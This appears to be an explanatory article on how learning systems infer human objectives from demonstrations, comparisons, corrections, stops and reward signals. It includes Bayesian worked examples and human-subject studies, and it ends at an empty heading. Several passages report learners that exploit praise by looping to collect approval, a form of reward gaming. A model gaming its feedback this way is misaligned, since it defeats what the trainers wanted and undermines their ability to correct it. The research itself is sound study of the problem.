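# Inferring human objectives from mixed and unlabelled feedback

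## What is a feedback mode, and when does it go undeclared?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their actions, instead of following a goal that an engineer wrote in advance. The person may demonstrate the task, choose between two of the program's attempts, give a spoken order, or push the machine by hand. Each of these acts gives a different kind of evidence about what the person wants, and most methods can interpret an act only if its type is specified.

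*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table while someone sits nearby. The person moves the arm towards the table. This may be a demonstration of the whole task, in which case the entire path is an example to follow. It may be a correction to only that stretch of the motion, because the mug was travelling too high. Or the person may have bumped the arm while reaching for a newspaper, in which case the push has nothing to do with the coffee.

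Engineers who work on robot safety take the accident seriously. Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, trained two neural networks on estimates of the force that a person exerts on the arm. One network detects human contact and the other classifies it as intentional or accidental. After an accidental contact the robot moves out of the way, and after an intentional one it yields in a way that depends on where the hand is. It treats a push on the working end of the arm as an attempt to correct the task, and a push anywhere else as an attempt to change the arm's posture (to move an elbow out of the way, say) while the mug carries on as before. This posture change is a fourth reading of the same push, and the researchers assumed the rule that separates it from a correction. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot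 Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) lists working out what the person intended as an optional step after the robot has classed a contact as intentional.

Losey and colleagues argue that an intentional push is evidence about what the person wanted all along, so the robot should change how it does the rest of the task. Conventional controllers instead treat the push as a disturbance, and the arm gives way but returns to its old path once the person lets go. A robot that learns from a push to stay closer to one table will also stay closer to a second table. This generalisation is the main attraction of learning wishes rather than motions, but it is also why a misreading matters. If the robot mistakes a bump for a correction, it will change its behaviour at tables where nobody touched it.

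### The basic terms

The *objective* is what the person wants the system to achieve. Reward learning represents it as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or trajectory, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. A state is a snapshot of the situation, such as the positions of the arm's joints and the mug. An action is something the system can do in that state, and a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete trip from cabinet to table. A *policy* is the system's rule for picking actions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a probability for each action in each state. Given a reward function, standard methods can search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

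In the mug example, the reward function is a weighted sum, *θ · φ*, minus a penalty for the effort the person spends on pushing. Here *φ* is a list of measurable features, such as how upright the mug is and how far it is from the table, and *θ* is a list of weights that set how much each feature matters. The robot can measure the features, but only the person knows the weights.

Since the learner cannot observe the weights, it assigns probabilities to candidate reward functions. Its *prior* is the probability it gives each candidate before the feedback arrives. The *likelihood* is how probable the feedback would be if a given candidate were the true reward function. The *posterior* is the probability of each candidate after the feedback. The learner calculates it by multiplying each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

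The mode determines the likelihood. If the push is a correction, a downward push is more probable from someone who wants the mug low than from someone who wants it high, so the posterior shifts toward wanting the mug low. An accidental push is equally probable whatever the person wants, so the posterior stays the same as the prior.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a feedback type as a kind of interaction in which a human conveys some information about their preferences. The term *feedback mode* is slightly narrower here. It means the kind of act a person performs when giving a piece of feedback, which determines how the feedback depends on the objective. A mode is *undeclared* when nobody tells the learner which one it is, so the learner must assume or infer it.

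### The main modes

- In a demonstration the person carries out the whole task, and the learner treats the resulting trajectory as close to the best one available. In the version of Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the person guides the arm by hand and the robot stays passive throughout.
- In a comparison the person watches two or more trajectories and picks the better one. The answer carries no information about anything the trajectories have in common. If both trips end at the same spot on the table, the learner finds out nothing about where the mug should go.
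- A rating is a score for a single trajectory. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this puts a heavy burden of consistency on the person, who has no second trajectory to measure against.
- Reward and punishment are signals of approval and disapproval, often a single bit each. They look like ratings on a two-point scale, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model a punishment as a sign that the person had expected a better trajectory than the one the robot produced.
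- An instruction tells the system what to do: "Avoid the rug."
- A description tells the system what outcome the person is after and leaves the choice of actions open: "The rug should stay clean." Kaufmann and colleagues report a study in which instructions worked better for systems with little autonomy and descriptions for systems with a lot of it, which is one reason to keep the two apart.
- In a correction the person changes part of what the system is doing or has done. If the person steps in halfway, the learner can only estimate what the system would have gone on to do; if the person edits a finished trajectory, both versions are there to compare.
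- In a stop the person halts the system. The alternative was to let it continue, so the learner can conclude that standing still beats whatever was coming next. It gets no hint of what would have been better still.

The boundaries between feedback modes are less firm than a list suggests. Suppose a person hands back an improved version of the robot's trajectory. One earlier method treated the improved trajectory as a demonstration, but Jeon and colleagues point out that it works just as naturally as a comparison between the robot's trajectory and the person's. The two readings differ in the *choice set*, the options from which the learner assumes the person chose. A demonstration is assumed to beat every trajectory the person could have shown, while the winner of a comparison only has to beat the loser. The same act therefore rules out many more candidate reward functions when it is read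 as a demonstration. To that extent, the researcher decides the mode, and a person who "declares" it may not have the researcher's distinction in mind.

People also reveal information without giving feedback. Jeon and colleagues describe a room with two routes to a goal, a paved path and a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have evidently been avoiding it, and a robot can infer that it should too.

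### What can go undeclared

The most obvious thing a learner can lack is the feedback's mode. The hand on the arm can leave the mode unclear, and so can speech. "Careful with the mug" might be an instruction for the next few seconds, a punishment for the last few, or a description of what the speaker cares about in general.

A learner can know the feedback mode without knowing the person's intent. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* person, who acts to achieve the objective, from a *pedagogic* one, who acts to teach the objective to an observer. In the paper's example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether they may also walk on the grass by watching someone walk to a goal. If grass is allowed, a literal walker is equally likely to take either surface, while a pedagogic walker always takes the grass to show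 that it is allowed.

Now the walker takes the pavement. Let the prior be even, so that "grass allowed" and "grass forbidden" each have probability 1/2. For a literal walker, the likelihood of choosing the pavement is 1/2 if grass is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden. The posterior probability that grass is allowed is then

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

A pedagogic walker would never take the pavement if grass were allowed, so the likelihood of that choice is 0, and so is the posterior probability that grass is allowed. Both walkers gave a demonstration, and both took the same path. If the robot wrongly assumes the walker is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is banned, even though the walker may have chosen the pavement at random. It misses most of what a teacher was trying to convey if it wrongly assumes the walker is literal. Milli and Dragan note that in practice it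 may be hard to know which kind of person the robot faces, and that people may differ from one another.

Third, a learner may not know what the signal itself means. An *unlabelled signal* is a word, gesture or brain response whose meaning nobody has given to the learner. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes work in which a robot acts, waits, and receives a symbol from its user. The symbol may mean that the action was correct or incorrect, or it may name an action. The user may also say nothing. The robot has to simultaneously estimate the reward function, the protocol the user is following and the meanings of the symbols.

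That robot lacks both the mode and the meaning, but a learner can lack just one. It may know that every sound is an evaluation of its last move but not know which sound means "yes". Or it may understand the word "left" but not know whether the speaker is ordering the next move or commenting on the last one.

Undeclared feedback differs from what machine learning usually calls "unlabelled data", where an unlabelled trajectory is one that nobody has judged. Kaufmann and colleagues describe systems that train a reward function on the episodes people have labelled, then use the unlabelled episodes to practise and explore. Those unlabelled episodes lack a human reaction, and the remedy is to ask for one, though this can be expensive. With undeclared feedback, the person has already reacted, but the learner doesn't know how to interpret the reaction. Collecting more reactions of the same kind may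 or may not solve that problem.

### One interface per mode, and where that stops working

Designers normally avoid this problem by building a separate interface for each mode. The survey by Zhang and colleagues treats evaluative feedback and preferences as different frameworks. In evaluative feedback, a trainer watches the system perform and reacts to its decisions as they happen. In the preference framework, the trainer sees two behaviours and picks one, so a click on the left-hand video can only be a comparison. The designer has fixed the likelihood before any data arrive, and the learner doesn't have to infer the mode.

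Even systems built to accept several modes tend to work this way. Mehta and Losey say it makes no sense to confine a teacher to one type of interaction. A person might guide a robot arm through attaching a chair leg, later correct the leg's angle, and then rank the robot's attempts. Their method learns a single reward function from all three kinds of feedback. But users select the kind they are giving on a user interface, and the default order in the experiments is demonstrations, then corrections, then rankings. Only the first interaction in their algorithm can add a demonstration.

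A menu is sensible engineering because it takes the user very little effort and removes a source of error that even clever inference might not. But it does not settle the user's intent, since someone who has selected "demonstration" may still be walking on the grass to make a point. It also relies on people using each channel as the designer meant, which they do not always do, and in some settings a menu is not available.

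Open-ended speech is the clearest example of feedback whose mode goes undeclared. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that natural language can express a preference or suggest a concrete change. It can also refer to a single step or a whole episode. A system could require people to announce the type of each sentence before they say it, but that would defeat the purpose of letting them talk.

Under shared physical control, a person and a robot move an arm together. The arm responds to the sum of their forces, so a record of the motion alone does not show how much the person contributed. Estimating the person's force helps, but it does not show how much of the push they intended. Losey and colleagues found that people who try to correct an arm with many joints often change things they didn't mean to. For example, someone lowering a mug held by the arm may also tilt it. They therefore had the robot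 learn about only one feature from each push, the one that best fits the push. The robot is still guessing what the person meant, within a feedback mode that the researchers had already assumed.

Logs of past interaction also leave the feedback mode undeclared. Lopes and Montesano's list of the positions a teacher can occupy includes the demonstrator who is completely unaware that a learner is observing and collecting data. The people in a log were mostly doing something other than teaching, and it is too late to ask them to choose from a set of feedback modes. The learner has to assume the modes or infer them from the log.

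Where the menu is missing, two questions arise. The first is *identifiability*, or whether unlimited feedback would single out the objective, or at least a set of objectives that agree on what to do, if nobody ever declared the modes. The second is how badly the learned reward function fails if the learner misreads the mode. Misreading the mode is a form of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the learner's model of the person and how the person behaves. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. An answer to one question does not settle the other. For example, a robot that takes every bump for a correction can grow steadily more confident in the wrong height for the mug, even where a robot with a better model could have recovered the right height from the same pushes.

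## How does a piece of feedback become evidence about the objective?

Each feedback mode needs its own likelihood, and researchers used to derive these one mode at a time. Jeon and colleagues proposed *reward-rational choice*, a single method for deriving all of them. It treats feedback as a choice among several things the person could have done, and the learner assumes that people tend to choose options that lead to high reward. Recent work still starts from this method. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for every feedback mode it covers.

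### The Boltzmann model

The designer starts with the set of options the person could choose from, called the choice set C. The *grounding*, ψ, maps each option to the trajectories it stands for. This mapping is needed because a reward function scores trajectories, and a lot of feedback doesn't come as a trajectory. For example, a reward function can't directly score the sentence "Do not go over the water", so Jeon and colleagues ground it in all the trajectories that stay off the water and score it by the average reward of those trajectories.

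The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the *Boltzmann model*. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose there are two options, one point of reward apart. Someone with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, someone with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time, and someone with β = 0 tosses a coin. Since β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, a value of β means nothing until the designer fixes the scale of the rewards.

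In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace the exponential in the Boltzmann model to Luce's choice axiom, from mathematical psychology. The axiom implies that people pick each option in proportion to its desirability, and the Boltzmann model follows if desirability grows exponentially with reward. Jeon and colleagues reach the same formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for something good enough. If we know only that someone's choices fall short of the best available reward by an amount ε on average, the most cautious distribution to assume is the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out distribution that fits this fact. This is the Boltzmann distribution. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and β falls as ε grows, so β can be read as a measure of how close the person's choices come to the best available reward.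 This argument is about what to assume when we know very little about a person, and it provides no evidence that people choose this way.

Bobu and colleagues collected some evidence against the Boltzmann model. They showed people routes around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on the left and one on the right, 47.5% of people went left. A second group saw the same left-hand route with three very similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model counts these as three separate options, so it predicts that only 23% will go left, but 41% did. The researchers' own model, LESS, gives less weight to an option that has many close neighbours, and it predicts 47.5%. LESS fits better, although with only 37 people in the second group, the study could easily have missed a moderate error in its prediction. Counting similar options separately is a bigger problem for robots than for shoppers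 choosing between brands, because a robot arm can follow endless slightly different paths to the same place.

### From a choice to a belief

The formula gives the likelihood of the person's choice, which the learner combines with the prior. The learner has to recompute the sum in the denominator for each candidate reward function, because each candidate scores the rejected options differently. The rejected options therefore also provide evidence about the reward function. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys this instruction perfectly, but someone who wanted it to stand still would more probably have said so. A learner whose choice set includes an instruction to stand still can infer that the person probably wanted something else.

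The sum also makes the method hard to compute, because a robot arm has too many possible trajectories to list. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual workarounds, including restricting the problem to finitely many states, assuming a linear reward function, and sampling.

The calculation gets simpler when β is very large. A highly rational person almost never picks anything but the best option, so feedback turns into a set of inequalities:

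r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in the choice set.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for the mug robot, each inequality cuts the space of possible weights with a flat plane and discards one side. Larian and colleagues compared feedback modes this way. A comparison, a correction or a stop makes one cut, while a demonstration makes many. With five pieces of feedback from each mode, demonstrations left the smallest region of surviving weights and stops left the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A teacher can compare any two trajectories, including two bad ones, whereas demonstrations show only the best behaviour.

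The inequalities are convenient, but a single mistake by the person makes the learner permanently discard the true reward function. With a finite β, the same mistake only lowers the probability of that function.

### Likelihoods for five modes

The table applies the recipe to five modes. It follows Jeon and colleagues, and r(A) means the reward of trajectory A.

| Mode | Choice set | Grounding | Likelihood |
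|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, person picks A | The two trajectories on show, A and B | Each stands for itself | exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))] |
| Demonstration of A | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Each stands for itself | exp(β·r(A)) / Σ exp(β·r(X)), summed over every trajectory X |
| Reward and punishment, person gives +1 | +1 and −1 | +1 stands for what the robot did, −1 for what the person expected it to do | exp(β·r(done)) / [exp(β·r(done)) + exp(β·r(expected))] |
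| Stop | Switch off, or do nothing | "Off" stands for the trajectory so far followed by standing still; "do nothing" stands for the trajectory the robot was going to complete | exp(β·r(halted)) / [exp(β·r(halted)) + exp(β·r(completed))] |
| Hand-written proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The trajectories the robot would take in the training environment if it followed that function | exp(β · average true reward of those trajectories), divided by the sum of the same quantity over every function the designer might have written |

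Comparisons are the easy case because the person sees the whole choice set. The formula in that row is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is also standard for training reward functions for language models.

Researchers who share the general recipe don't always use the same choice set for demonstrations. In the table, the whole trajectory is one choice. Larian and colleagues treat it as a series of smaller choices, one action per state, and so do Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) in *MAVRL*. They score each action by the total reward the person can expect to collect after taking it, then multiply the probabilities of the actions along the trajectory. The learner only has to sum over the actions available at each step.

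The stop mode comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot proposes an action and waits, and the human can let it proceed or switch it off. A rational human switches it off only if the action would be worse for her than nothing happening, so the robot can treat being switched off as evidence about the action. An accidental power cut would not be evidence, because nobody chose it. (The paper's β runs backwards, with 0 for a perfectly rational human.) Jeon and colleagues extended the idea from single actions to trajectories. Because the human's choice set also includes doing nothing, letting the robot carry on when she could have switched it off is feedback too.

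Baur and colleagues instead model the chance that the person steps in at any moment as depending on the mistakes the robot has made so far, with older mistakes counting for less. The two models can lead to different interpretations of the same stop. Suppose the mug robot takes a long, sloppy detour, and someone switches it off just as it finally heads for the right spot on the table. In Baur and colleagues' model, the earlier mistakes explain the stop. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the stop is evidence against what the robot was about to do, even though that was the only part of the trip it was getting right.

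The last row covers an engineer who writes a reward function by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call this function a *proxy* and argue that it is only evidence about what the engineer wants. In their example, Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. She doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava, so her function doesn't penalise lava, and a robot that took the function literally would drive through it.

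The likelihood in the table depends on the assumption that Alice chose her function because it produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Those maps had no lava, so functions that differ only in their weight on lava would have produced identical behaviour on them. The robot therefore learns a lot about how Alice values grass but nothing about how she values lava. If it then plans for the worst reward function it still considers plausible, it goes round the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold.

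The paper also offers an approximation that shows what β does. The robot computes how it would behave on the training map if it followed the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. A higher β means the robot assumes Alice is better at writing reward functions, so it counts more demonstrations.

### Why "+1" means "better than I expected"

The row for reward and punishment departs from the obvious reading of "+1", in which the person hands out reward directly and the robot should collect as much of it as possible. Jeon and colleagues reject that reading because of an experiment by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

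The participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the fastest route that avoided the green ones. After each step they moved a slider between −50, where the labels included a mild electric shock, and 50, where they included treats. Each person had one of three dogs. In its first two attempts, the "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, the "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and the "good" dog took the best route. On the third attempt every dog took the detour, so everyone was judging the same first step. The average score for that step was 9.8 from people with the bad dog, −18.3 from those with the alright dog and −10.8 from those with the good dog.

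If the slider measured the value of the step, these averages should have been about the same. Instead the sign depended on what the dog had done before, and the difference between the "bad" group and each of the others was statistically significant. This is good evidence against the literal reading, but weaker evidence for the exact formula in the table. People with an "alright" dog saw what they had reason to expect, so under the formula they were equally likely to reward and to punish, but they mostly punished. Perhaps they were comparing the dog with the fastest route, which the instructions had asked for, as well as with its own past.

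MacGlashan and colleagues point to earlier research in which learners that treated approval as reward found cycles of behaviour that kept earning approval. For example, a dog praised for stepping back onto the path can step off and on again to get more praise. Trainers also tend to praise less as the learner improves, which may be due to fatigue but is also what we would expect if they are praising improvement. A learner that treats praise as reward will then lower its estimate of the behaviour's value. MacGlashan and colleagues report that in their robot tests, TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as samples of the reward, could unlearn good behaviour for this reason.

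Researchers don't agree on whether to treat all scores as relative. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use ratings from 1 to 10 and train the reward function to reproduce the number. This is reasonable in their experiments because a program calculates the ratings from the true reward. Baur and colleagues use only the order of the ratings. In their likelihood, a 7 means that the trajectory's quality, plus some noise, fell between two cut-off points, which needn't be evenly spaced.

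### The same trajectory, read in two modes

A small example shows how much the mode matters. There are three possible trajectories and two candidate objectives, with these rewards:

| Trajectory | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The learner starts with equal priors and β = 1. The person offers A.

Suppose the learner treats this as a comparison in which the person preferred A to B. The likelihood is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 under objective 1 and e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73 under objective 2. A beats B by one point under both objectives, so the two likelihoods are equal at any β and the odds stay even.

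Now suppose the learner treats A as a demonstration chosen from all three trajectories. The likelihood is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 under objective 1, and e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e²) = 0.245 under objective 2. The posterior probability of objective 1 is

0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.73.

With β = 2 it would be 0.88, and with β = 5 it would be 0.99.

The person offered the same trajectory both times, so the difference in evidence comes entirely from the type of feedback. Someone with objective 2 would have liked C best. C wasn't available in the comparison, so not picking it isn't evidence either way. In the demonstration, the person could have shown C and didn't, which counts against objective 2.

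Demonstrations do not always carry more information than comparisons. If the person had preferred A to C in a comparison, the likelihoods would have been 0.88 and 0.27, and the probability of objective 1 would have risen to 0.77, slightly higher than after the demonstration. Adding B to the options makes A less probable under both objectives, but the fall is larger under objective 1 (from 0.88 to 0.665) than under objective 2 (from 0.27 to 0.245), so choosing A becomes slightly weaker evidence for objective 1. The evidence from reward and punishment also depends on the unseen alternative. When the robot performs A and the person gives it +1, the probability of objective 1 rises to 0.77 if the person had expected C, but does not change if the person had expected B.

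### Combining several pieces of feedback

When the learner knows the mode of every item, Jeon and colleagues combine them by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r).

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β. Suppose the person demonstrates A and later, in a comparison, prefers B to C. The demonstration gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for objective 1. The comparison has a likelihood of 0.73 under objective 1 and 0.12 under objective 2, a ratio of 6.1. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 17 to 1 for objective 1, or a probability of 0.94.

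Jeon and colleagues tried a combination of this kind on a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate settings of the weights. After they supplied a proxy reward that worked in two training scenes, many of the remaining settings would still have moved the arm badly in two other scenes. They then added one improved trajectory and one comparison, after which every remaining setting gave the best motion in all four scenes. This was a best case, because they used the inequality version and gave error-free feedback in modes they had declared.

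The product formula assumes that the items are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know the objective, seeing one item does not help us predict the next. This assumption fails when people repeat the same mistake. Suppose someone demonstrates A five times only because they have never noticed that B and C exist. The formula multiplies five factors of about 2.7 to give odds of 148 to 1 for objective 1, although the demonstrations contain no information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model of Alice, which treats her errors as random and independent and cannot represent a systematic bias.

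Independence also fails when the person can choose among several modes of feedback. Jeon and colleagues note that switching a robot off means something different if the person could have corrected it instead, so the choice of mode is also evidence about the objective.

### What the designer has to supply

The formula can't be used until a designer specifies the choice set, the grounding and β. The mode determines the general form of the first two, so a learner that doesn't know the mode doesn't know which row of the table to use. Even when the mode is known, the designer has to guess the details.

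Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe what can happen when a robot is wrong about the choice set, the options a person was choosing from. A shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts with flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, bigger bag beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations with random choice sets, the typical mistake of this kind made no difference to how well the robot performed, but the rare bad cases were very bad. In the worst, the person chooses the best option they have, but it is the worst in the set the robot imagines, so the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward function.

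Choice sets can also reflect what is convenient for training. Metz and colleagues turn each demonstration into a comparison with the behaviour of a random policy, because this worked better than comparing demonstrations with other imperfect attempts. The demonstrator was not actually choosing between expert and random behaviour.

Groundings have equally large effects. When Jeon and colleagues ground a push on a robot arm, they bend the rest of the trajectory smoothly to fit the push but hold its two ends in place. Every option in the choice set therefore ends at the same point, so no push can teach the robot that it is taking the mug to the wrong spot. For reward and punishment, the designer has to supply the trajectory the person expected, which exists only in the person's head and changes as the robot improves.

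When feedback comes in several modes, β also acts as a weight, since a mode with a higher β affects the posterior more. A designer who guesses each β is therefore partly setting the balance between modes by hand, although Baur and colleagues present not having to do so as an advantage of the product formula. Metz and colleagues assume an infinite β in their baseline experiments, which is safe there because a program generated the feedback without errors. With feedback from real people, a designer can instead fit β for each mode if they have some feedback on a task with a known objective.

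## Do people use feedback channels the way learners assume?

To choose a likelihood for an interface, a designer has to know how people use it. Designers usually assume that people press a reward button only to judge something the learner has just done. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have tested assumptions like this by watching people train simulated robots, virtual dogs and game characters. They have found that people send several kinds of feedback through one channel, and that the same signal can mean different things as the learner improves.

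### Rewards for things the learner has not done yet

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied people who trained a simulated kitchen robot by sending it rewards. The robot used reinforcement learning, so it treated each reward as feedback on what it had already done. The trainers did reward past actions, but they also sent rewards to steer what the robot did next.

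Suppose the robot has just put down a spoon, and the trainer wants it to pick up a bowl next. The trainer sends a reward as an instruction to go for the bowl, but the robot learns that putting down spoons is good. The usual correction for human reaction time makes this worse. MacGlashan and colleagues put the typical delay between an event and the feedback on it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so their learner, which makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, credits feedback to an action several steps back. If the trainer meant the feedback for the next action, this moves the credit even further from the right action.

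Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, also observed that people adjust their training as they form an idea of how the learner works. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, report that people also use the feedback channel to try to motivate the learner, as they might encourage a struggling child.

One remedy is to give people more buttons. Thomaz and Breazeal changed their robot to accept guidance, and in a second user study, learning improved significantly on several measures. Cederborg and colleagues report that a separate button for encouragement made people less likely to send encouragement through the evaluation channel, which also improved learning. This supports building one interface per mode, although the extra button reduced the mixing but did not eliminate it. The designers also had to learn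 how people were using the reward button before they knew which buttons to add.

### Rewards as messages

Even when people are judging a past action, they may not intend their praise as something for the learner to collect. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, set out two hypotheses about this, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested them further in 2019. Under the first, a treat is an incentive, and the teacher expects the dog to do whatever brings in the most treats. Under the second, a treat is a message that the last action was correct. The teacher then expects the dog to work out the target behaviour, π*, from all the messages so far:

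P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × … × P(fₙ | sₙ, aₙ, π*),

where fᵢ is the feedback that followed action aᵢ in state sᵢ. This is the same kind of Bayesian update as before, except that the unknown is a policy instead of a reward function.

The two hypotheses predict the same feedback if the task is to press one lever once, but different feedback if the learner can return to where it started. The researchers used a grid of nine tiles, with a path running up the left side and along the top to a house, and four garden tiles in the remaining corner. The dog had to reach the house without entering the garden. A dog that goes up, up, right, down, down and left ends up back at the start. A teacher who praises correct steps and scolds incorrect ones will praise four of these steps (three along the path and one out of the garden) and scold two. A dog that wants praise could therefore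 do better by repeating this loop forever than by going to the house. If teachers think of praise as an incentive, we would expect them to avoid rewarding such loops.

People mostly didn't use feedback channels the way learners assume. In the first experiment, 39 crowd workers judged 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog, on a slider from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats). The six-step loop earned an average net reward of 1.20, and 36 of the 39 people rewarded at least one of the five loops checked. Few thought the scoldings would deter the dog, since 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

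Ho and colleagues found almost no difference between physical and verbal feedback. Of 40 people given a slider with only physical labels (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), 36 rewarded a loop, as did 35 of another 40 given a slider with only verbal labels. The researchers tested the labels separately because people might treat a biscuit as an incentive and "Good dog!" as a message, which would make results from a slider that mixes them hard to interpret.

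A more serious worry is that people mean praise as an incentive but fail to foresee the loops. In three further experiments, 540 people trained learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. Four of the six were reward-maximizing algorithms, which learned to stay on the path and collect praise instead of entering the house. People could watch this happen over ten rounds, yet they did not cut their praise for steps along the path any more than people training the other two algorithms. Simulated teachers that used rewards as incentives could train all six, so the task was possible. The pattern was the same when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy.

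This is strong evidence that people don't naturally supply rewards for a learner to maximise. It is weaker evidence that they have a consistent message in mind, since some may have seen that something was wrong but not known how to fix it. Ho and colleagues also found that people's messages differed. When they grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their patterns of feedback, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. Misunderstanding the task cannot explain most of this second cluster, because 11 of the 16 had written beforehand that the dog should go to the house. Ho and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same data, which measured similarity differently, put 17 people in each cluster, and only one of the 39 used rewards as incentives.

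People therefore used the slider to give at least two kinds of feedback. Some meant "that was the right move", while others meant something closer to "the path is a good place to be", which is a description. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they mentioned keeping to the path and avoiding the garden as well as reaching the house. Teachers told only to get the dog home might have cared less about the type of tile.

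These participants were crowd workers training imaginary dogs, and their treats were free. Someone with a real dog and a limited supply of biscuits has more reason to think about incentives. But *Punishment* reports related evidence from outside animal training. It found that people expect a punishment that communicates something but takes nothing from the offender to be as effective as one that imposes a loss.

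### Feedback that depends on what the learner usually does

If feedback is a message about whether a step was correct, the same step should always get the same message. The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues contradicts this too. People praised or punished the same step depending on how their dog had behaved before. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage*:

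A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected total if it follows that policy from state s onward, so it is the average of the Q values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that state.

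Suppose that walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10, and that the dog makes a single choice between them. The same detour then has three different advantages:

| What the dog usually does | V | Value of the detour | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the green squares | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Takes the detour | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Takes the best route | 10 | 6 | −4 |

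MacGlashan and colleagues show that feedback that follows the advantage reproduces three sensible training habits. The trainer praises larger improvements more. The trainer also praises a good action less as the learner takes it up, because V rises towards the value of that action. And the trainer can reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the learner can do better.

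To give feedback like this, a trainer needs to know the learner's current policy, which is visible only through its actions. People seem to be good at inferring it. Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it received. After each round, people rated the dog's ability, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true chance of a correct step. They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the previous round (0.44).

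People do not follow the advantage exactly. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed the task perfectly for seven rounds in a row. The advantage of a correct step is then zero, so praise should have stopped. Praise fell steadily, and in the next round the net reward for the six-step loop was no longer distinguishable from zero. But people still gave about 0.43 for a correct step in that round, on a scale where "Good dog!" was 0.5. The advantage also doesn't explain why people punished a dog for repeating its usual detour. MacGlashan and colleagues had also told people how good their dog was and shown them examples, so the effect could be smaller when trainers have to judge the dog's ability themselves.

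If people's feedback depends even partly on the learner's current policy, the learner cannot treat a +10 from the first day and a +10 from the last day as the same measurement. The early score may mean "better than usual" for behaviour that would be a disappointment by the last day. Interpreting the scores in an old log therefore also requires a record of how the learner was behaving when it received each one.

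### What silence means

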